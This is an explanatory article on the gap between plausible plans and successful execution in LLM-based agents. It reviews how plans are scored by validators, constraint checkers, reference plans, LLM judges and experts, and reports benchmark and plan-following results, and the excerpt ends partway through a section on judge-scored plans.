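# The gap between plausible plans and successful execution in AI agents

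## What counts as a plan, as execution and as success

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as clicking through a website, editing files or moving a robot arm, while a large language model chooses what to do. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text full of recipes, manuals and how-to guides, so they can write a sensible-looking list of steps for almost any task. Reaching the goal is harder, and since at least 2022 researchers have recorded agents that produce a plan people judge to be good and then fail at the task. People who build agents want to know where the failure happens so that they can fix it, while those who assess risk want to know whether a convincing written plan for something harmful means that anyone could carry it out.

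### One errand, from request to result

Textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra et al., 2026) keeps that definition and reserves "LLM-agent" for a language model that can call external tools. Such an agent works in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a text version of the current web page, and picks an action. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the changed page as the next observation. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches its step limit.

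One everyday errand is to find the location and opening hours of the GameStop (a video-game shop chain) closest to zip code 90028 and set that branch as the home store. A person might break it down like this.

| Subgoal | Actions beneath it |
|---|---|
| Open the store finder | Close the cookie notice; click "Stores" |
| Find the branch nearest to 90028 and its hours | Click the search box; type the zip code; press search; open the nearest result |
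| Make that branch the home store | Click "Set as home store"; check that the page now shows it |

The left-hand column is a plan, a statement made before acting of which steps to take and in what order. Everything on the right belongs to execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, defining execution as carrying out the planned steps.

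The GameStop errand comes from *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), which tested agents on 104 such tasks on live websites. The human-written plans averaged 3.04 subgoals, and an agent following them took 7.08 actions on average. After working on a subgoal, the paper's agent uses a language model to check whether the page now shows the intended result. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent replans, either continuing from the last subgoal it completed or starting over.

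End-to-end success depends only on the final result. An agent that finds the right branch and reports its hours but doesn't set the home store has failed, even if its plan was good. It may also stop without noticing that it has failed. Aghzal and colleagues saw models enter a zip code and treat the step as done without checking what the search returned.

The line between planning and execution is partly a matter of choice. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, point out that an action at one level is a task at the level below. "Take the train" is a single step in a travel plan, but the traveller still has to buy a ticket, find the platform and find a seat. An agent that turns "open the store finder" into clicks also plans on a small scale. Comparisons between studies have to allow for this, because one study may count a wrong click as an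 execution error where another, with more detailed plans, would count it as a planning error.

### Plausible plans and sound plans

Calling a plan "good" can mean that it is plausible or that it is sound. A plan is plausible if a reader or grader judges it to be good, and sound if carrying out every step correctly would achieve the goal. A grader can establish plausibility by reading the plan, but soundness depends on facts about the environment that the grader may not have.

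Aghzal and colleagues included an example of a bad plan and a better one in the instructions they gave their models. The task is to find the cheapest red t-shirt on a shopping site. The bad plan is to log in with an example username and password, then select "Nike Red T-Shirt 330". It reads well, but the credentials are made up, nobody asked for a login, and the planner has not yet seen any search results to pick that shirt from. The better plan is to search for "red t-shirt", filter by low price and take the top result.

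Whether a plan is sound also depends on who will carry it out. If someone tells a kitchen robot about a spilled drink, its language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner. That is reasonable advice in a house that has one, but useless to a robot that cannot operate it.

Other failures begin with a plan that has no obvious flaw. In one run that Aghzal and colleagues reproduce, the agent had to find the deals available at Great Escape, a park run by the Six Flags chain. It planned to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. It got as far as the drop-down menu for choosing a park, where it failed three times to select "Great Escape Park", clicking the menu between attempts, and it never found the deals.

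A plausible plan can therefore fail in two ways. The plan may be unsound, so that even flawless execution would miss the goal, or something may go wrong while the agent carries out a sound plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes both failures in current systems, where an agent may stray from its plan or faithfully follow one that does not suit the task.

### How the two losses combine

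Elementary probability ties the losses together. Consider all the tasks for which an agent has written a plausible plan. Each plan is either sound or unsound, so

P(success) = P(sound) × P(success | sound) + P(unsound) × P(success | unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that the plan is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the plans are sound, that the agent succeeds on 40% of the tasks with sound plans, and that it succeeds on 20% of the tasks with unsound ones. Then

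P(success) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38

The agent succeeds in 38 of 100 attempts, although 90 began with a plan that would have worked. Making all 100 plans sound would raise its overall success rate only to 40%. Doubling its success rate on sound plans, from 40% to 80%, would raise the overall rate to 74%.

A very different agent could have the same success rate. If only 40% of its plans were sound, and it succeeded with 80% of those and 10% of the rest, its success rate would again be 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38. Better planning could raise this second agent's success rate to as much as 80%. We can't tell from a 38% success rate alone which agent produced it or which repair is worth making.

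The term for unsound plans is needed because agents can improvise. Such a plan by definition does not reach the goal, but an agent sees the result of each action and can depart from what it wrote. An agent that planned to change its home store under "account settings", and found no such option there, might notice a store finder at the top of the page and use that instead. Ghallab and colleagues regard this kind of improvisation as normal. In their example, a traveller from Trento to Canberra sets out with a deliberately incomplete plan, skips lunch in Milan for lack of time, and has to revise the route when a delay in Hong Kong makes the last connection impossible.

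An agent can succeed without a written plan. In the pilot study of *VReAct* (2026), an agent design with built-in checks on its own work, 12 of the 15 runs that executed no plan gave a correct answer, compared with 1 of the 12 runs that executed one. The comparison cannot establish that planning does harm, because the runs were few, came from several configurations and were sorted after the fact.

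### Where the distinction came from

For a long time, researchers had little reason to separate sound plans from successful ones. Classical planning, the branch of AI that grew out of work at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, assumed that the world changes only when a single agent acts. Its best-known program, STRIPS, described each action by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false, then searched for a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to the goal. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) listed the program's assumptions, which were that actions happen one at a time, that they are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing else changes in the meantime. Under those assumptions a sound plan always succeeds, so P(success | sound) in the formula above equals one.

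STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. The state of the world after an action often differed from what STRIPS had predicted, so Shakey's builders added a second program to supervise execution. After each step, this program checked whether the facts that the rest of the plan relied on were true, then continued, repeated a step or called for a new plan.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, illustrate the idea with an imagined case. A robot is supposed to push a box under a window and climb on it, but another box is already there. The supervising program detects that this box can be used instead, and the robot continues. Today's agent loops have the same outline. Even so, most research continued to focus on planners. Four decades later, Ghallab and colleagues complained that their field had developed "many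 planners, but very few actors".

The question became pressing again when language models could write plans for everyday tasks without anyone first coding the actions and their effects. Two robotics papers from 2022 scored plans separately from the results of carrying them out. The models in both are now many generations old, so the figures are of historical interest.

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues asked models for step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks in a simulated home. Ten annotators judged whether each task could be completed with the steps given. They approved 77.86% of the plans from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, and 70.05% of plans written by people. The difference is within the margin of error, and the people could use only a fixed vocabulary of actions, so it is safest to conclude that the model's plans looked about as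 good as human ones. The simulator then checked whether each plan used permitted actions on recognisable objects, in a common-sense order (such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk). Only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans passed.

That figure makes the plans look worse than they were, because some failed only on wording. For example, "I first walk to the bedroom" did not match the required "walk to" followed by a place. Huang and colleagues then had a second language model replace each step, as it was written, with the closest of 47,522 permitted actions, and they began each request with an example from a similar task. With these changes, 73.05% of the plans passed the simulator's check, but the annotators' approval fell to 66.13%, partly because some plans now ended too early. The study assumed a controller able to perform steps like "grab cup", so it did not test physical skill and is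 mostly evidence about plans that are plausible but not sound.

The other paper, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), describes SayCan, a system that chose actions for a real robot in a kitchen from a list of skills the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge". At each step, a language model scored how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a separate learned function estimated the chance that the robot could complete the skill from where it stood. The system multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. This is the success formula applied to one step, without the term for improvisation, because a skill that fails counts as making no progress.

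Three people rated whether the chosen sequence of skills was right for the instruction, regardless of what the robot then did, and three rated from video whether the robot had done what was asked. Two votes out of three decided each question. The last column below shows the second score divided by the first.

| Test | Right skills chosen | Instruction carried out | Carried out, as a share of right choices |
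|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, PaLM as the language model | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Real kitchen, PaLM | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Same robot, FLAN as the language model | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| Added drawer tasks, PaLM | 100% | 33% | 33% |

The first three rows cover 101 instructions each, and the drawer row covers only 21. SayCan's "plan" is also looser than the one defined earlier, since the system picks skills one at a time as the robot acts. Still, the results clearly show that planning and execution losses can change separately. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model, made the choices worse but left the robot's success with good choices almost unchanged. Moving from the mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, to the real one barely affected the choices but made the robot worse at carrying them out. In the drawer tasks, every plan was right, but two thirds of the attempts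 failed because the robot's handling skills broke down when it had to chain them together.

### Isolating one loss at a time

Dividing one score by another, as in that table, can mislead because easy tasks tend both to get sound plans and to go well. A high success rate among sound plans may therefore partly reflect how easy the tasks were. An experiment can avoid this by keeping either the plan or the execution fixed.

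One way to isolate execution is to hold the plan fixed and vary the executor, meaning whatever carries out the plan. Aghzal and colleagues gave the same human-written plans to three small commercial models, which completed 36.4%, 29.2% and 17.3% of the tasks. Since the plans were identical, the differences come from execution. Sinha and colleagues go further by using a task that requires only execution. They give the model a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, tell it which words to look up at each turn, and ask for a running total. The model needs no strategy or outside knowledge, so a wrong total is an execution error. They argue that other researchers have mistaken such errors for an inability to reason.

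The opposite design holds the executor fixed and varies the plan. SayCan did this early on when it swapped PaLM for FLAN. Aghzal and colleagues had one model carry out human plans, plans it wrote in ordinary English, and plans it wrote in PDDL, a formal planning notation that makes every step's preconditions and effects explicit. The human plans worked best, and the PDDL plans did almost as well.

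Both designs have weaknesses. Researchers can only presume that a human-written plan is sound. Aghzal and colleagues derived theirs from checkpoints that experts had marked for Mind2Web-Live, the collection of web tasks introduced in *WebCanvas* (2024). A language model turned the checkpoints into steps, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. If a few of those plans didn't suit the websites as they were at the time of testing, the researchers would have counted the resulting failures as execution errors. Replanning creates a different problem, because an agent that rewrites its plan partway through is no longer working from the plan that the experimenters fixed. Aghzal and colleagues wanted to know whether replanning helps, so they report results with and without it, and readers can examine the two sets separately.

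## How plans are scored without being carried out

Running an agent to the end takes time and money, and when a run fails, the planner's mistakes are hard to separate from the executor's. Many researchers therefore score the written plan by itself, using formal validators, constraint checkers, reference plans, language models acting as judges, or human experts. These methods apply different standards for a good plan, and a plan that fails outright under one can still score fairly well under another.

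### Formal validators

A validator simulates a plan inside a simplified, fully specified world. Someone first has to describe that world, usually in two files of PDDL, the formal notation mentioned earlier. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that one file defines the kinds of object and the available actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. The other lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The validator reads both files and the plan, and keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. It checks each action's preconditions against the list, then updates the list with the action's effects. A plan is valid if every check succeeds and the goal holds at the end.

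*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) gives a small example in which a robot hand can hold one block at a time. Block c is on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is a tower with b on c and c on a. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, proposed four steps: pick up c, stack c on a, stack b on c, stack a on b. VAL, a widely used validator, rejects the first step because "pick up" applies only to blocks on the table. Lifting c off another block requires "unstack".

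Even with that word corrected, the plan would fail at the third step, which requires the hand to be holding b. The hand would be empty by then, because it would have lifted c off a and put it straight back. The shortest valid plan has two steps, and VAL would check it like this.

| Step | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | c is on a; a and b are on the table; nothing is on b or c; the hand is empty |
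| Pick up b | b is on the table, nothing is on b, the hand is empty: all true | The hand holds b |
| Stack b on c | The hand holds b, nothing is on c: both true | b is on c, c is on a, the hand is empty: goal reached |

A plan can also contain only legal actions and still miss the goal. Armony and colleagues tested this in Satellite, a domain where the planner has to point and calibrate satellites to photograph the right targets. OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each reached the goal with 39% of their plans. But 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans contained no illegal action, compared with 74% of Claude's, so almost all of GPT 6 Sol's failures were legal plans that missed the goal.

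A validator misses any defect that depends on a fact outside the formal description. Daneshi and colleagues give the example of a conference trip whose formal model might cover the cities, transport and places to visit, but omit the total budget and the hotel's check-in time. A plan could then be valid and still fail at the booking stage.

### Constraint checkers

Few people would write a PDDL file to plan a holiday, so for trips and schedules, researchers write a script that tests the finished plan against a list of rules. TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day itineraries, is the best-known example. Its script takes the itinerary in a fixed format, together with the traveller's requirements and a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. It checks eight kinds of common-sense rule, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice, and five kinds of hard constraint, such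 as the budget. An itinerary passes only if it satisfies all of them.

Such a script cannot detect a fault that nobody wrote a rule for. An itinerary might satisfy every constraint and still be exhausting or dull. *TripScore* (2025) tries to cover such faults by first requiring the right format, then applying common-sense checks, and using a language model to grade softer qualities.

### Comparison with a reference plan

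Another approach measures how closely the new plan resembles one known to work. Armony and colleagues use a classical planner to produce up to five good plans for each problem, then use the one most like the model's plan as the reference. An action scores 1 if it is identical to one in the reference and in the same position, 0.5 if identical but misplaced, 0.25 if only the type of action is right, 0.125 if the type is wrong but the objects partly match, and 0 if it resembles nothing in the reference.

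The four steps of Gemma's block-stacking plan score 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.125, an average of 0.47, even though the first step is impossible. The measure would therefore be a poor guide to whether a plan works. Armony and colleagues designed it to show how far a failed plan is from a working one, which a plain "invalid" cannot do.

The opposite error is to mark down a good plan because it differs from the reference. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found this error in NATURAL PLAN, a benchmark of calendar, meeting and trip problems written in ordinary English. Some calendar problems had several valid solutions but only one accepted answer. In the trip problems, the reference answers counted a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 counted it only in the departure city. A model can lose most of its marks because of this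 difference, even if it planned well.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no formal model and can grade a plan for almost any task. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its judge and gives it the user's request, the available tools, the plan and one example of a correct plan. The judge marks the plan correct or incorrect, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and identifies which of six errors it contains: a misunderstood goal, missing work, a broken constraint, faulty logic, a misused tool or an invented fact. It is told to assess whether the plan could solve the task, and not to penalise it for differing from the example.

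Sun and colleagues compared this judge with human labels on 720 cases. The judge agreed with the labels 92.2% of the time, but this fell to 80.8% when it had no example to look at. It more often accepted incorrect plans than rejected correct ones. It accepted 97% of the plans that people had labelled correct, but about one in ten of the plans it accepted were ones people had labelled incorrect.

Judges can also be inconsistent. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark the same set of plans three times. The measured success rate on meeting problems varied by 12 percentage points between markings, and the average spread across seven task sets was 6.8 points. They add that a judge may be unable to solve the problem it is marking. A judge also has only the information in its prompt. Sun and colleagues tell the planners to assume that all tools work perfectly, so "correct"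 in their benchmark means correct if the tools behave as described.

### Expert rating

Experts can rate plans that nobody has formalised and that have no reference plan to compare against. They can also judge a plan unwise, which a validator cannot do. They are the usual choice for rating research proposals, where testing a rating requires doing the research.

The main weakness of human judges is that they read the plan without running it. Keeping track of every object through 30 steps is tedious, and people overlook gaps that would stop a machine, as the annotators in Huang and colleagues' household study sometimes did. Expert time is also expensive, so researchers often use experts to check an automatic judge on a sample of plans, as Sun and colleagues did.

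### Three benchmarks and their scores over time

PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) gives models classical planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Some versions replace words like "stack" with unrelated ones so that a model cannot rely on familiar associations. TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN followed in 2024, and all three initially served as evidence that language models plan badly.

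| Problems | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, disguised block-stacking | GPT-4: under 5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 97.0% |
| TravelPlanner, full itineraries | GPT-4: 0.6% | TriFlow, built on GPT-4o: 91.1% |
| NATURAL PLAN, trips | GPT-4: 31.1% | Gemini 3 Flash: 98.4% |

The Gemini scores come from La Malfa and colleagues, whose paper now covers models released in 2026. They used an LLM judge, whereas PlanBench's early scores came from a validator. Small differences between the two sets of scores therefore mean little, but the change is large enough to leave no doubt about its direction.

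On TravelPlanner, by contrast, most of the improvement probably came from the system built around the model. *TriFlow* (2025) uses several cooperating agents to retrieve travel information, draft an itinerary and revise it up to eight times, but its underlying model, GPT-4o, came out only about a year after GPT-4. TriFlow's score also covers the 180 validation tasks, while the 0.6% comes from the larger test set.

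Progress has been uneven even among recent models. La Malfa and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 7.3% and 49.3% on four PlanBench task sets, while Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 96.8% on each. The older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect how it was run more than its ability. On NATURAL PLAN, GPT-5.4 solved 82.9% of calendar problems and 85.3% of meeting problems but only 5.3% of trips, which looks very much like a result of the dispute over travel days. Another travel benchmark, *TravelEval* (2026), found GPT-5 only marginally better than GPT-4o, and only on some measures, but GPT-5 is well behind the current models.

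### Do language models need outside verifiers?

PlanBench's early results supported a broader argument by one of its creators, Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. He argued that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves or be trusted to check their own work, but can still be useful for suggesting plans. He proposed having a model suggest a plan, outside verifiers check it for faults, and the model try again with their feedback until a plan passes.

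Results from early 2025 still fitted that view fairly well. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that reasons at length before answering, solved 63.4%. Models did well at stacking blocks and running lifts, but poorly at mixing drinks with a limited set of glasses and shakers.

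Corrêa and colleagues then found that newer reasoning models had caught up with classical planners. They generated 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every answer with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools. The strongest classical planner solved 234 with half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. In its reasoning, it recognised four of the eight domains despite the changed names, so remembering them may have helped, but it solved only seven fewer problems across the other four.

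Armony and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from plans generated between June and September 2026. The first action was illegal in 39% of 10,521 plans. However, their sample includes small open models, and most of their prompts described the problem in English. In the Satellite domain, 57% of plans reached the goal when the prompt used PDDL, compared with 3% when it used plain English with no example. Corrêa and colleagues used PDDL throughout and added two worked examples and a list of common pitfalls. The two studies are compatible if planning ability depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

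The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for the best models on formally described problems. The argument for outside checking holds up better, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 problems unsolved and nothing in a model's output guarantees that a plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to separate valid plans from invalid ones. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, calling an outside planner raised GPT-5.4 to 90% on one PlanBench task set and 100% on the other three, but it didn't improve Gemini 3 Flash, which was already close to perfect.

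Self-checking is more useful than one would expect from Kambhampati's argument, though outside criticism helps more. When Sun and colleagues had InternVL3.5-241B, an open model, review its own plans against the six error types, the share of sampled tasks for which it wrote correct plans rose from 22% to 51%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the critic, the share rose to 60%. But Claude is also a language model and offers none of a validator's guarantees. For long tasks, Daneshi and colleagues still recommend having a classical planner set the overall sequence and language-model agents handle the individual steps.

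### The Agent Planning Benchmark

PDDL problems are very different from the requests people make of agents. The Agent Planning Benchmark contains 4,209 cases in 22 categories, from spreadsheets to travel, and some include images or video. One case provides photographs of a restaurant table and a menu. The model must plan how to identify the drinks, add up their cost, apply any discount, a 10% service charge and a 7% tax, split the bill between three people and produce a receipt.

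The cases fall into five settings:

- 1,109 ask for a complete plan before any action.
- 900 show a partly finished task and ask for the next one to three actions.
- 1,500 add irrelevant tools that look useful.
- 300 break a tool and supply a substitute under another name.
- 400 cannot be solved, and the right response is to say so.

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, none newer than late 2025. The table gives results for five. "Average grade" is the judge's grade for complete plans. The last column is the share of broken-tool cases in which the model switched to the intended substitute.

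| Model | Complete plans correct | Average grade | Next actions correct | Switched to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 0.91 | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 0.89 | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 0.86 | 77.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 0.64 | 60.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 0.62 | 57.6% | 42.3% |

GPT-4o's plans received an average grade of 0.62, but four in five were wrong. On the benchmark's scale, a plan graded 0.6 has the main idea but fails because it gets a key component wrong. Reporting only average grades therefore makes weak planners look much better than they are.

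The added tools hurt complete plans most. GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy on next actions fell by less than seven points. A model that must choose every tool in advance has more chances to pick a wrong one and gets no feedback that might expose the mistake.

The models also often failed to refuse unsolvable tasks. They usually noticed when a request contradicted itself, and GPT-5 refused 80% of these requests. But it refused only 40% of requests that depended on information it could not have, such as a restaurant "we discussed in the morning meeting". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19% of those and 16% of the tasks from which the researchers had removed an essential tool. In the remaining cases, the models generally produced plans that may read well but cannot be sound.

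### SIMMER and latent failures

A robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step is possible, so an ordinary validator would not flag an error, but the salad is unsafe to eat. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, call this a latent failure, a mistake that spoils the plan's goal without stopping the plan. Some latent failures are reversible, such as forgetting to salt the soup, but nothing the robot does later can make the contaminated salad safe.

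SIMMER tests for such mistakes with a simulated kitchen of 77 actions and 262 objects, built from online recipes. Its program checks preconditions like any validator, but it also tracks how contamination spreads by contact. After the last step, it checks for contaminated, raw or unwashed food and for appliances left on. When a step is impossible, the program records an immediate failure and continues, so it can still find these other problems in the same plan. Lu and colleagues ran six models on 100 cooking tasks that needed about 27 actions each.

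| Model | Plans free of error | With an immediate failure | With a latent failure | With an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% |

These numbers partly reflect strict rules. For instance, the kitchen's eggs start out dirty, and cracking one without washing it counts as a mistake. The basic prompt included the rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time, but nothing about food safety. GPT-5.4 also ran at its low reasoning setting.

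Lu and colleagues then told the models to predict each action's effects before committing to it and to check for hazards such as shared cutting boards. GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%, but this run used the high reasoning setting, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the new prompt. When the prompt's two parts were tested separately, tracking the state of the kitchen cut GPT-5.4's immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged. Checking for hazards halved the latent failures but barely affected the immediate ones.

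When GPT-5.4 worked one step at a time and saw the result of each action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The kitchen's feedback shows immediately when an action is impossible but not when a board is contaminated, and the extra actions taken during replanning create more opportunities to spread the contamination.

### What a high planning score establishes

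An ordinary validity check, which tests only preconditions, would have passed many flawed kitchen plans in SIMMER. Of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 26 had no immediate failure and would have passed, but 13 of those had latent failures that would have spoiled the meal or left the kitchen unsafe. For Gemini 3 Flash, 34 plans would have passed, and 17 of those had latent failures.

A pass from a validator proves that a plan is sound in the modeled world, which may be enough for a block-stacking puzzle and far too little for a dinner. A high score from a judge or an expert is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the plan is plausible and more likely to be sound. Neither result measures whether the agent can carry out the plan. A perfect plan for the GameStop errand would get the same score whether or not the agent could operate the website's menus. Only experiments that run the plans can show whether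 agents with better-scored plans succeed more often.

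## Whether better plans lead to more success

A person who reads an agent's plan before approving it wants to know whether, among plans from the same model, the better-looking ones succeed more often. A company choosing between models wants to know whether the models that write the best plans also succeed most often as agents. A developer wants to know whether improving a plan would make the agent more likely to succeed. These questions can have different answers. For instance, a model might succeed equally often with its good and bad plans, but still succeed more often than a second model that writes worse plans.

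### Whether agents follow their own plans

A plan makes little difference if the agent ignores it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, three open-weight models (anyone can download them) that are well behind the leading commercial ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks:

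- ALFWorld has 134 household chores in a text simulation.
- Mind2Web has 1,341 tasks on websites.
- WebArena has another 204 web tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported bugs in real software, which the agent has to fix.

Each model worked under three conditions. With no plan, it simply chose one action after another. With a plan as text, it wrote a plan first and then chose actions in the same way, so the plan was in view but nothing forced the agent to follow it. With an enforced plan, a separate program controlled the order of the work. The model first picked one of four planning styles, each of which had its own executor:

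- The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps.
- The sequential executor can revise the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands them to "workers", which are further calls to the same model.
- The search executor writes several competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a language model pick the best run.

For the plan-as-text condition, a rule-based program matched the steps of each plan to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the program could check happened in the stated order, though extra actions in between were allowed. In one run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to try two countertops before it found the mug, which did not count against it.

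By this standard, agents usually did not follow their plans. The share of runs that followed the plan ranged from 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 68% for DeepSeek on WebArena, and it was below 50% in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen's results show that the share also fell as plans got longer.

| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
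| 3 or fewer | 67% | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| 4–5 | 37% | 32% | 22% | 59% |
| 6–7 | 10% | 18% | 14% | 40% |
| 8–10 | 1% | 9% | 6% | 18% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

Some of this decline comes from the all-or-nothing standard, since a longer plan has more steps to miss. If an agent had a 77% chance of following each step, it would fully follow about 31% of plans with four or five steps, 18% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with eight to ten. Qwen's results on Mind2Web are close to these rates, so it may have been just as likely to follow each step in long plans as in short ones.

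The measurement is also noisy. Two people judged whether 100 of the ALFWorld runs followed their plans, and they agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each person was similar (0.31 and 0.34). It is often unclear whether a run followed its plan, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

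Runs that stay closer to the plan do tend to go better. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a bug-fixing program that can use different language models. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan, which is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the fix. They scored each run from 0 to 1 on three things: how many phases it included, how many came in the right order, and how far it avoided other kinds of activity. They then combined the scores as

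compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has covered two of the four phases (0.5), has two of the four in the right order (0.5) and has done nothing else (1). Its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

Compliance with the plan was higher overall in the runs that fixed the bug. That doesn't prove that following the plan helped, because a hard bug can cause an agent both to depart from its plan and to fail. GPT-5 mini, one of the four models, did change its approach depending on how hard the problem was.

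### What enforcing the plan adds

Enforcing the plan is a better test, because the experimenters decide whether the agent has to follow it. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed on two of the benchmarks in Oota and colleagues' study.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, model picks the style | Enforced, best single style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
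| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |

Writing a plan and leaving it in view had little effect on success. Across all four benchmarks, it raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six, never by more than five percentage points. Enforced execution did much better on two of the benchmarks, most notably raising DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92.

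The 0.92 comes from using the search executor on every task, a choice the researchers could identify as best only after seeing the results. When DeepSeek chose the style for each task, it reached 0.72. The models did not match styles to tasks well, since randomly shuffling their choices among the tasks would have given about the same success rate.

The search executor also gets more attempts. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek wrote and ran an average of 3.3 candidate plans per task. To see how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the no-plan agent three times on each task and had the same judge pick the best run. That agent completed 52.6% of tasks, and would have completed 60.0% if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one. Extra attempts account for only a minor part of the gain on ALFWorld. They account for all of it on SWE-bench, where three no-plan attempts with a judge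 did slightly better than search (41.0% versus 40.0%).

Most of the ALFWorld gain came from the extra work executors did during the task, such as revising the plan or breaking it into smaller jobs, rather than from following a written plan. The predefined executor, which only follows the plan, raised DeepSeek's score from 48.0% to just 55.6%. The sequential executor reached 63.3% and the hierarchical one 84.0%, and neither ran several full attempts and chose among them. The hierarchical executor also generally used more computation.

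### Whether higher-scored plans succeed more often

Oota and colleagues also had an LLM judge score each ALFWorld plan written by DeepSeek and Qwen. The judge saw the goal, the available tools and the plan, but nothing that happened afterwards. It gave 3 to a well-structured, feasible and efficient plan, 2 to one with minor problems, 1 to one with gaps that could prevent success, and 0 to one that would not work.

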